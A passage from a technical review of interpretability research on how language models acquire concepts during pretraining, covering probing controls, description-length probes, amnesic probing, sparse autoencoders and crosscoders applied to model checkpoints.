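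Control tasks have weaknesses of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they do not resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model, so it depends on them too.

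Selectivity is hard to interpret. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). The second layer may represent grammar better, or, as Hewitt and Liang acknowledge, it may only make individual words harder to recognise.

Researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would lead to success on a task. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could have done well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among hidden states at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their shuffled counterparts, so position alone doesn't explain their scores. Controls like this can't rule out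 shortcuts that researchers haven't thought of.

Another check keeps the real labels but replaces the trained model with an untrained one. An untrained network still gives different words different vectors and mixes in information from neighbouring words, which can be enough for a probe to learn from. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) shows why shuffled labels are no substitute for this check. Before any training, a probe could locate a signal injected into a 32-billion-parameter model 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. A researcher who compared only these two numbers might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned this ability.

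*Decodable but Not Actionable* applied the same untrained baseline to two decodable properties. Pretraining raised the F1 score by 0.17 to 0.22 for one of them but by only 0.04 to 0.05 for the other. The baseline shows how much training adds to a score, but not whether that gain comes from the concept itself or from something that correlates with it.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Probes can also reach similarly high accuracy on very different hidden states. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. Their measure, the description length, is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

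In the simpler of their two methods, the sender first transmits a small block of labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is:

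L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state, labels already sent)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, and the sum runs over all later labels. The total is low if the probe predicts well after training on only a few examples.

A probe with two hidden layers, trained on ELMo's word embeddings (the vectors that go into ELMo's first layer), predicted random tags with 96.3% accuracy and real tags with 93.7%. But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight settings, but the real tags had the shorter description length in all ten.

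They also compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, with description lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits. But for coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), one of the two methods of calculating description length gave a slightly shorter code for the random model's second layer than for the trained model's. Description length removes much of the need to tune the probe, but it still measures how easily an outside classifier can extract a concept.

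### From one measurement to a history

Researchers can track a model's learning by training new probes on each checkpoint with the same labelled data. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) did this with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*. Both are masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token.

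One study trained RoBERTa on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and probed its checkpoints for grammar and meaning. The grammatical tasks covered parts of speech, types of phrase and the structure of whole sentences. The probe for sentence structure fits a linear transformation under which the distances between words match their distances in the grammatical tree. Scores on the grammatical tasks peaked after 30 to 60 epochs. Scores for named entities, such as people and places, and for semantic roles (who did what to whom) kept improving after that.

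Nikoulina and colleagues address the criticism that a probe may learn the task itself. They argue that because they compare hidden states using the same kind of probe and vectors of the same size, any difference in scores must come from the hidden states. This is a good defence against the charge that the scores are too high overall, but a weaker one against the finding in *Probing via Prompting* that a probe's ability to memorise depends on the hidden states. If words become easier to recognise during training, scores could rise without any change in how the model represents grammar. However, they also cite earlier work in which description length showed the same trends as ordinary probes.

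Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, built a much more detailed history with description-length probes. They used MultiBERTs, which are BERT models that differ in their random starting values. The earliest published checkpoint, at 20,000 training steps, already contained most of the information they were looking for, so they repeated the first part of training and saved 29 more checkpoints for each model, for a total of 290 checkpoints from five runs of two million steps. On every checkpoint they trained a linear probe for each of nine tasks, 2,610 probes in all.

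Scores on most tasks rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training. Those for parts of speech and text topic came within 10% of their final values in that period. Grammatical dependencies and coreference took until about step 100,000 to get that close, and scores for named entities kept improving after that. Scores for sentiment and logical inference between sentences had a second, smaller rise after step 100,000.

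Topic is not a grammatical concept, so its early appearance complicates the idea that syntax comes first. The results for individual labels suggest another explanation. Determiners, pronouns, times and numbers stabilised early, while nouns, people and organisations kept improving. The categories that kept improving are open-ended, so new members keep appearing throughout training.

Probes on untrained models already scored above 60% F1 for parts of speech and coreference, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured each description length relative to that of the untrained model. This measure showed progress that the F1 scores did not. The description length for parts of speech kept falling after the F1 score had levelled off. On question answering, the linear probes did little better than guessing, but their description length also fell during training.

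Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also fine-tuned every model parameter for each task, starting from five of the checkpoints, to check that the timing of learning did not depend on linear probes. Performance on most tasks again improved most between steps 1,000 and 20,000. They describe the study as correlational and say that researchers still need to confirm the pattern in larger models that predict the next token.

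### Probing for what a program does

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) studied next-token prediction on texts whose meaning is exactly defined. The texts were programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 programs of six to ten instructions, each preceded by five examples of a grid before and after the program ran. The training data did not include the grids in between.

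At regular intervals during training, Jin and Rinard had the model write programs for new examples and recorded its hidden states after each instruction. They then trained probes to predict where the robot would be after that instruction, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. They combined the three accuracies into one score.

During the first half of training, the model's programs were repetitive, and only about 10% were correct. At one point it wrote the same nine instructions whatever the examples were. The probe scores in this phase were erratic and sometimes high, because there was hardly any variety to predict. During the next quarter of training, the programs became diverse and the probe scores fell to their lowest point. In the last quarter, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to more than 90%, and the probe scores rose with it. Over the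 second half of training, a straight-line fit between the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs had an R² of 0.904, meaning it accounted for about 90% of the variation.

Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither depends on the other. There might also be a simpler explanation for the probe's success, which is that the hidden states contain only a list of the instructions so far and the probe itself learns to work out the robot's position from it. Random labels cannot test this explanation because they are unrelated to how instructions combine.

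Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the instructions meant. In one version, they swapped the meanings of "turn right" and "turn left". In another, they gave all five instructions new meanings; "turn right", for example, meant "move forward". They traced the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new positions from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list of instructions, a probe should be able to learn one set of meanings as easily as another.

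At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2% with the real meanings, 57.3% with left and right exchanged, and 53.1% with the more drastic changes. The gaps also grew as the model wrote more correct programs. This comparison is better evidence than the R² of 0.904 because it controls for what the probe can learn by itself. But the gaps are modest, at 6 to 10 points. For a probe with two hidden layers, exchanging left and right lowered the score only from 82.3% to 80.6%.

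### Decodable and emerged

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) distinguishes between decodable information and information that has emerged from pretraining, which probing studies often conflate. Information has emerged only if the transformer's trained weights are responsible for it.

They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters apart from the embeddings. Each model then received a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence such as "The dog took a long walk in the park". A probe had to mark where the answer began and ended. Griffiths and Musolesi compared the frozen model with an untrained one and with full fine-tuning, and computed an emergence score:

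E = (F1 frozen − F1 untrained) / (F1 fine-tuned − F1 untrained)

| Transformer parameters | Untrained F1 | Frozen F1 | Fine-tuned F1 | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The frozen models scored 12 to 19 points higher than the untrained ones. The emergence score falls with model size because larger models gain more from fine-tuning, even though they also gain more from pretraining. The gap between the frozen and fine-tuned models doesn't show whether fine-tuning adds information or makes existing information accessible to a linear probe.

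Griffiths and Musolesi also let the token embeddings of the "frozen" models change along with the probe, because the marker between the question and the sentence had never served that purpose in pretraining. In a stricter version, only the marker's embedding and the probe could change. The advantage over untrained models then disappeared in the two smaller models and shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger ones. Both of these remaining gaps were statistically significant, which is evidence that some knowledge of semantic roles emerged from pretraining, but much less than the first comparison suggests. The stricter version may be too severe for the small models, because all adaptation to the task has to pass through a single token.

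Griffiths and Musolesi also probed every fifth epoch of pretraining. Scores rose during the first 10 to 20 epochs and then changed little, except in the largest model, which was still improving when its training ended.

### Decodable and used

None of these checks shows whether a model uses a concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a property, such as the tense of a verb or the number of its subject, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes for the property scored about the same on both groups of models. A probe can also become accurate before the model's own answers do. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a probe reached 98.3% accuracy early in training, while the model's answers were still at chance.

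A direct test is to remove the concept and measure the effect. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's last hidden states and deleted the directions it relied on. They repeated this with a new probe each time until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to the readout and measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

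Removing information about 12 broad parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information left word prediction at 94%. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was masked, as it usually is in BERT's training, removing information about the beginnings of phrases lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

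Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage from removing the property. Six is a small sample, and one result is hard to interpret. Removing grammatical dependencies reduced word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but this required deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%. The test also covers only the part of the model after the deletion. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its earlier layers but not at the end.

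Removal can also hurt prediction for a reason that has little to do with grammar. Knowing a word's part of speech greatly narrows down which word it is, so deleting the part of speech from a vector also deletes much of what the readout needs to identify the word. Nikoulina and colleagues proved that the damage should grow with ρ = H(T) / H(W), where H(T) is the information in the labels and H(W) is the information in the text, both of which can be estimated without the model. They confirmed this in experiments with real tags and with artificial ones made by merging the rarest tags step by step. The damage shows that the deleted information was useful for prediction, but not that the model treats parts of speech as categories.

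Many researchers use a quicker test and delete only the direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this does not remove the concept. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first entry. Deleting that entry makes the probe fail, but a new probe can read y from the second. The model's performance collapses if it relies on the first entry and stays the same if it relies on the second, but the hidden state still contains y in both cases.

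Jiang found this pattern in small models trained to track simple properties of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case tested. On two of the tasks, the models lost between 0 and 4.9% of their performance after this deletion, which would suggest that they did not use the information. When Jiang deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, the models lost 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases. They lost less than 4% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions.

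Repeated deletion also has limits. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, which Jiang fine-tuned on the same kind of task, new probes often still did better than chance after 256 directions were deleted. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a concept could survive in a nonlinear form.

A probe's accuracy also does not show where the model does the computation. Jiang examined every layer of the 160-million-parameter model on a task that required counting open brackets. Probes were most accurate at the last layer, at 98.8%, but deleting the probe's direction hurt performance most four layers earlier, lowering it by an average of 30 points. The layer where a concept is easiest to decode may therefore not be where the model depends on it most.

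## The sparse-dictionary view, in which meaning is built from many learned features

Sparse-dictionary learning treats each hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a long list, and learns the list from the hidden states without labels. Researchers have extended the method from word vectors to the hidden states of transformers, with dictionaries of thousands or millions of features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

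A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes a hidden state h and computes an activation for each feature, which is zero for most of them. The decoder multiplies each activation by the feature's direction and adds up the results. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

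ĥ = Dz + b

Here z is the list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Each feature has a row in the encoder matrix E and a column in the decoder matrix D, and the column is the feature's direction. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b and c.

The activation rule determines which features count as active. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold that the autoencoder learns for each feature.

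With ReLU, training minimises this loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The directions must have a fixed length; otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. TopK needs no penalty, since K already limits the number of active features.

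A made-up example in two dimensions shows why the rule matters. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) for plural, (0.6, 0.8) for animal and (−0.8, 0.6) for past tense. The hidden state (1.2, 1.6) contains the animal feature at strength 2 and nothing else. Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1.2, 2 and 0. The 1.2 for plural is false, and appears only because the plural and animal directions overlap. ReLU would keep both positive numbers, and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 1.6). TopK with K = 1, or JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5, would keep only the animal feature and reconstruct the hidden state exactly. An encoder with ReLU could remove the false plural by subtracting 1.2 from every number, but the animal activation would then fall from 2 to 0.8. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty causes the same kind of shrinkage.

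"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (Gao et al., 2024) describes a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations. At this scale, many features can die, meaning they no longer activate on any text. Up to 90% of the features died in tests without countermeasures, but only 7% did in the final version.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden states at one layer with the reconstructions, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power, so even this dictionary left out a lot that the model used. A dictionary can also have a low reconstruction error without being informative. If it had unlimited features and only one was active at a time, it could give every hidden state its own entry, which would make the reconstruction perfect but explain nothing.

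### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, a researcher runs the model on a large amount of text, collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and looks for what they have in common. If a feature is most active on "children", "teachers" and "dogs", the label might be "plural nouns". Some researchers use another language model to do the labeling.

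Labels for features are often too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" got a high score in an automated test because it covers every passage that activates the feature, but it also covers many passages that don't. Finding those takes far more computation than reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

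Researchers choose a feature's label after seeing the evidence, so they are freer than with a probe to see a pattern that fits only some of that evidence.

### Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint

Fitting a new autoencoder to every checkpoint makes features hard to track through training, because the numbering of features is arbitrary and even two autoencoders trained on the same hidden states can learn partly different features. Matching features by direction doesn't solve this, because the model may move a concept to a new direction as it trains.

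Researchers can still compare how many features of each type the dictionaries contain. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) did this for LLM-jp, a family of models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters trained mainly on English and Japanese text. They trained separate TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, at different checkpoints and layers. They classified a feature as English if more than 90% of its activations came from English text, Japanese if more than 90% came from Japanese text, and mixed otherwise.

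They also scored how closely related in meaning a feature's tokens were. In their example, 50% of a feature's activations are on "dog", 40% on "cat" and 10% on "hat". The entropy of these shares, a measure of how spread out they are, is 0.41. Treating "dog" and "cat" as one group lowers it to 0.14, so the score is 1 − 0.14/0.41, or about 0.66.

In the 14th layer of the largest model, most features were mixed for the first 400 million tokens of training and had low scores, with no visible pattern in what activated them. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, features became more coherent and specific to one language. One was active on "give", "gave" and "given", and another on Japanese names of countries. Mixed features then became more common again, but with high scores, such as one that was active on "assign" and its Japanese equivalent. This last change was strongest in the middle layers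 and in the larger models.

A feature active on only one token automatically gets the maximum score of 1, so the rise in the middle period may partly reflect single-token features. An earlier version of the study, *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. It labelled 100 features by hand at each of six checkpoints of the 1.8-billion-parameter model and found that single-token features became more common first, and features for related meanings later.

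Inaba and colleagues also tested whether the bilingual features help the model. They ran the same text through the finished model and a checkpoint saved about 40 billion tokens into training. They took the part of the finished model's hidden state that came from 5,000 bilingual features, multiplied it by 0.1 and added it to the checkpoint's hidden state. The checkpoint's perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, fell from 22.43 to 21.96 across the two languages. It fell only to 22.28 with 5,000 English features and to 22.17 with 5,000 Japanese features.

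Bilingual features have an advantage in this average because they can be active in both languages. But they also helped slightly more than English features on English text (18.36 against 18.53) and slightly more than Japanese features on Japanese text (25.20 against 25.33). Inaba and colleagues matched the number of features but not the length of the vectors those features added, so the bilingual features may have helped more simply because their vectors were longer.

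Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, followed individual features through the training of a Pythia model. They trained an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, used it as the starting point for the next checkpoint's autoencoder, and so on to the last. Because hidden states change little between neighbouring checkpoints, a feature can keep the same index from one autoencoder to the next, and each new autoencoder needs less than a twentieth of the usual training.

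Features for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the start. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. The user authentication feature was active on both "authentication" and the programming term "getRole()". Feature directions often kept changing after the features' meanings had stabilized.

Some feature numbers changed their meaning during training. It is then hard to tell whether the old feature developed into a new one, or disappeared and a new feature took its number.

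### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method to compare layers and models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to checkpoints.

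The researcher runs the same passage through every checkpoint, which gives a hidden state hᵗ for each checkpoint t. The crosscoder combines these hidden states into one shared list of activations, then reconstructs each hidden state using a separate decoder:

z = σ(Σₜ Eᵗhᵗ + c)

ĥᵗ = Dᵗz + bᵗ

Here σ is the activation rule. Each feature is identified by its entry in the shared list z, so feature 500 stands for the same pattern of activity at every checkpoint, even if its direction, column 500 of Dᵗ, changes completely. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that treated features as the same only if they had the same direction.

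In its basic form, the loss is:

L = Σₜ ‖hᵗ − ĥᵗ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢᵗ‖

The vector dᵢᵗ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and its length ‖dᵢᵗ‖ is the decoder norm. Unlike in an ordinary autoencoder, this length can vary. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 2 on some passage, and decoder norms of 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1 at four successive checkpoints. It contributes vectors of length 0, 0.2, 1.6 and 2 to the four reconstructions. The penalty applies at every checkpoint, so training shrinks the norm at checkpoints where the feature doesn't improve the reconstruction. Researchers can therefore use the decoder norms to track when the feature was present and how strong it was.

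Because the penalty sums the norms, it discourages keeping a feature at checkpoints where it barely helps. If a feature has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint, giving it a norm of 0.1 at a second adds 0.1 to the sum. The square root of the summed squares would rise only from 1 to about 1.005, so a penalty on that would tend to leave features with small nonzero norms at such checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues use a version of JumpReLU that multiplies a feature's activation by its decoder norm and compares the product with the threshold. A feature can then be active on a passage at a late checkpoint but inactive on the same passage at an early one. This improves the reconstructions but leaves small positive decoder norms at checkpoints where a feature is absent.

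A feature's decoder norms have no absolute scale, because doubling all of them and halving the feature's activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Learning to Read Out*, which fits a crosscoder to the rows of the readout, therefore interprets the shape of a feature's norm curve but not its height. Ge and colleagues also rescale the hidden states of all checkpoints to the same average length, so their norms measure a feature's strength relative to everything else in the hidden state.

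A decoder norm also doesn't show which checkpoints determined a feature's activation. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) studied crosscoders fitted to several layers of a model and found that the decoder norms were spread evenly across the layers, but on average only one or two layers had much influence on each feature's activation. If the same is true across checkpoints, a feature could get its activation from the finished model and still have a sizeable norm at an early checkpoint, because something in the early hidden states correlates with it. However, Ge and colleagues checked their norms against linear probes and found that the two agreed well.

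Features that belong to only one of the compared models are the hardest to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues compared a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of these had no obvious meaning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that such features tend to be active too often and on too many unrelated things. Both notes are preliminary, but they are a reason for caution about features that seem to exist at a single checkpoint.

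### A turning point around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 published checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder for the small model had 98,304 features (128 per hidden-state dimension), and the one for the large model had 32,768. At each checkpoint, the crosscoders reconstructed the hidden states about as well as separate autoencoders.

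Most features fell into one of two groups. Some were present before any training, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These existed because even a random network gives different tokens different vectors, and they were the majority in the first two layers of the small model. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times afterwards, some abruptly and some gradually. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so these features could have begun to form several hundred steps earlier.

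Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Sixty percent is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that step or later.

These features also changed direction around step 1,000, with a typical feature ending up nearly perpendicular to its earlier direction. It then rotated more slowly, and at the end of training its direction still clearly resembled the one it had just after the turn. Matching features by direction across step 1,000 would therefore have failed.

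Part of this early rotation may be an artefact. Before step 1,000, most of these features had very small decoder norms, and noise can easily dominate the direction of a very short vector. A noisy early direction would look unrelated to the later one even if the model had not reorganised anything. The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence about the model because the features were strong by then.

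Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in two other runs of the small model and in a version of GPT-2 trained at Stanford. It also appeared when they fitted the crosscoder to different text or to only 16 checkpoints. In the GPT-2 model, however, the features present from the start did not peak at the beginning. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the large vectors that encode a token's position, which dominate the hidden states early in GPT-2's training.

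### Do complex features form later?

Ge and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 random features that had formed during training, based on the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly. Ratings ran from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that connects diverse contexts. More complex features tended to peak later in training (r = 0.309, p = 0.002). This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than 10% of the variation, so complexity is a weak predictor of when any particular feature will peak.

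Features with simple definitions appeared in a clearer order. In the larger model, previous-token features, whose activity depends on the previous word, appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a repeated sequence, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For example, if "Harry Potter" occurs earlier in a passage, an induction feature is active on the next "Harry" and helps predict "Potter". Features that are active throughout a specific kind of context appeared over the same period as induction features.

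Part of this order has a mechanical explanation. To continue a repeated sequence, a model has to find the word that followed "Harry" last time, and the known mechanism for this relies on information about which word came before which. So the order of these features need not come from a general rule that simple things are learned first.

Some features that seem to disappear during training may only have been replaced by other features for the same concept. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long repeated passages, each during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into even more features, although almost exactly one of them was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. Ge and colleagues say that such splitting is rare and mostly affects features that are active very often.

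### From features to a task

Ge and colleagues also tested which features the model uses, mainly on subject-verb agreement. In "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to choose "are" over "is" even though the nearest noun is singular. They measured the model's preference m for the correct verb and estimated how much each feature contributed to it:

contribution of feature i = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

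Here zᵢ′ is the feature's activation on a version of the example with singular and plural swapped, and ∂m/∂zᵢ is the rate at which the preference changes with the activation. The method averages this rate over ten points between the two activations because it may not be constant.

Two of the most important features were active on plural nouns, one of them only on plural subjects. Another feature marked compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk", and two more marked the ends of such phrases. The plural features formed first. Each of the other three was the largest contributor at different points in training, so the model kept changing how it did the task.

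The contributions are estimates, so Ge and colleagues checked them by removing features. Removing the top few dozen features destroyed the model's performance on agreement, and keeping only those features largely restored it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect.

This did not work for every task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". Removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features was not enough to restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task depends on interactions among many features.

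### Statistics first, features later

The model's loss falls steeply in the first 1,000 training steps, but few new features form in that time. Ge and colleagues propose that training has two phases. In the first, the model learns how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. In the second, it improves further by forming features in superposition.

To test the first part, they compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens. The gap closed quickly in early training, while the loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that uses only these frequencies. This also helps explain how the loss could fall with so few new features. To predict which token usually follows another, a model needs only the current token, which the features present from the start already encode.

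To test the second part, they measured how much of the space each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

The vector d̂ᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others scores 1. In the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, each feature overlaps with the other four and scores 0.4, so the five scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

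Around the turning point, the total across all features fell and then rose. In the small model, it eventually reached about 70% of the number of dimensions. Ge and colleagues conclude that the features present from the start first became more compressed, making room for the new ones.

The evidence is stronger for the first phase than for this compression. The total depends on the dictionary as well as the model, and was lower for the larger model, probably because its dictionary had only a third as many features. Nobody has shown that the model must finish learning the frequencies before it can form features, although the second phase closely follows the first.

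### From word endings to grammar

Ge and colleagues followed features through 32 checkpoints of closely related models. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used fewer checkpoints but a wider range of models, and focused on when each feature affects a task. They studied models with about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) and multilingual BLOOM families.

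For each model, they chose checkpoints where its accuracy on subject-verb agreement or its hidden states changed sharply. They then fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to two or three checkpoints at a time. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Their main comparison used checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The first two, at about steps 500 and 2,000, are on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found.

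Bayazit and colleagues measured how much a feature matters by its indirect effect (IE), which is the change in the following quantity when they set the feature's activation to zero:

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

If removing the feature makes the correct verb less likely compared with the wrong one, the effect is positive. They estimated the effects from gradients, as Ge and colleagues had done, and then calculated how each feature's effect was distributed across the checkpoints:

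relative indirect effect at checkpoint t = |IEᵗ| / Σₛ |IEˢ|

For example, effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at three checkpoints give shares of 20%, 60% and 20%. The shares do not show the size of the effects, so Bayazit and colleagues looked only at features with large effects on the task. The shares also do not show the sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can appear to have the same role at both.

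As a check, they removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time. The relative indirect effect agreed closely with the measured results, with average rank correlations of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. The corresponding ratio of decoder norms agreed less closely, at 0.787 and 0.843, and its correlation was only 0.316 in one comparison involving the earliest Pythia checkpoint. A decoder norm shows that a feature is present at a checkpoint, but the feature may contribute little to a given task. Similarly, a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use.

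The table shows the relative indirect effects of some of the Pythia features:

| What the feature is active on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
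| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Line breaks | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

Features early in training tended to be active on particular words or endings, and later ones on grammatical classes. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, so test scores alone would not have revealed the change in the features behind it.

The trend has exceptions. Features for line breaks, which are not an abstract grammatical category, were among the most important at the last checkpoints of both Pythia and OLMo. In OLMo, a feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at the earliest of the three checkpoints, after 4 billion tokens, whereas the similar feature in Pythia mattered mainly at the end. Bayazit and colleagues list 24 features for the three Pythia checkpoints but leave four unlabeled because they could not find a clear pattern.

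### Features shared between languages

Bayazit and colleagues found that the features BLOOM learned early in training were often specific to one language, such as a feature for the main verb of English sentences. Many of the early features shared by several languages were for punctuation. Later in training, more features for grammar and meaning worked across languages. One was active on words for "boss" in five languages, probably because the word was common in the test sentences.

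They measured the change by comparing the ten most important features for each language. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap was moderate after 6 billion tokens, slightly lower after 55 billion and much higher after 341 billion. For Hindi and Arabic it stayed low, and most of what Hindi shared with the other languages was punctuation.

Bayazit and colleagues attribute the difference partly to grammar. A Hindi verb can agree with its object as well as its subject, and the important features for Hindi carried more information about objects. But only 2% of the crosscoder's training text was Hindi and 5% was Arabic, compared with 35% English. Rare text contributes little to the training loss, so the crosscoder may have missed some of the structure in these languages.

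Inaba and colleagues also found that features become bilingual late in training. Because English and Japanese have different scripts, a common alphabet can't be the only reason languages share features. However, Inaba and colleagues counted all the features in a dictionary, while Bayazit and colleagues counted only the ten that mattered most for a task.

### The case for dictionaries, and their costs

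The strongest argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal concepts nobody would have thought to look for. For subject-verb agreement, the crosscoder found features for singular and plural nouns, and for the end of the phrase between the subject and the verb. A researcher using probes would certainly label nouns as singular or plural, but might not think to label the end of that phrase.

A dictionary also lets researchers test individual features. Because the decoder reconstructs each hidden state as a sum of features, they can remove just one and measure the effect. With a crosscoder, they can repeat the test at each checkpoint and find features that mattered only for part of training, which they would miss if they examined only the finished model.

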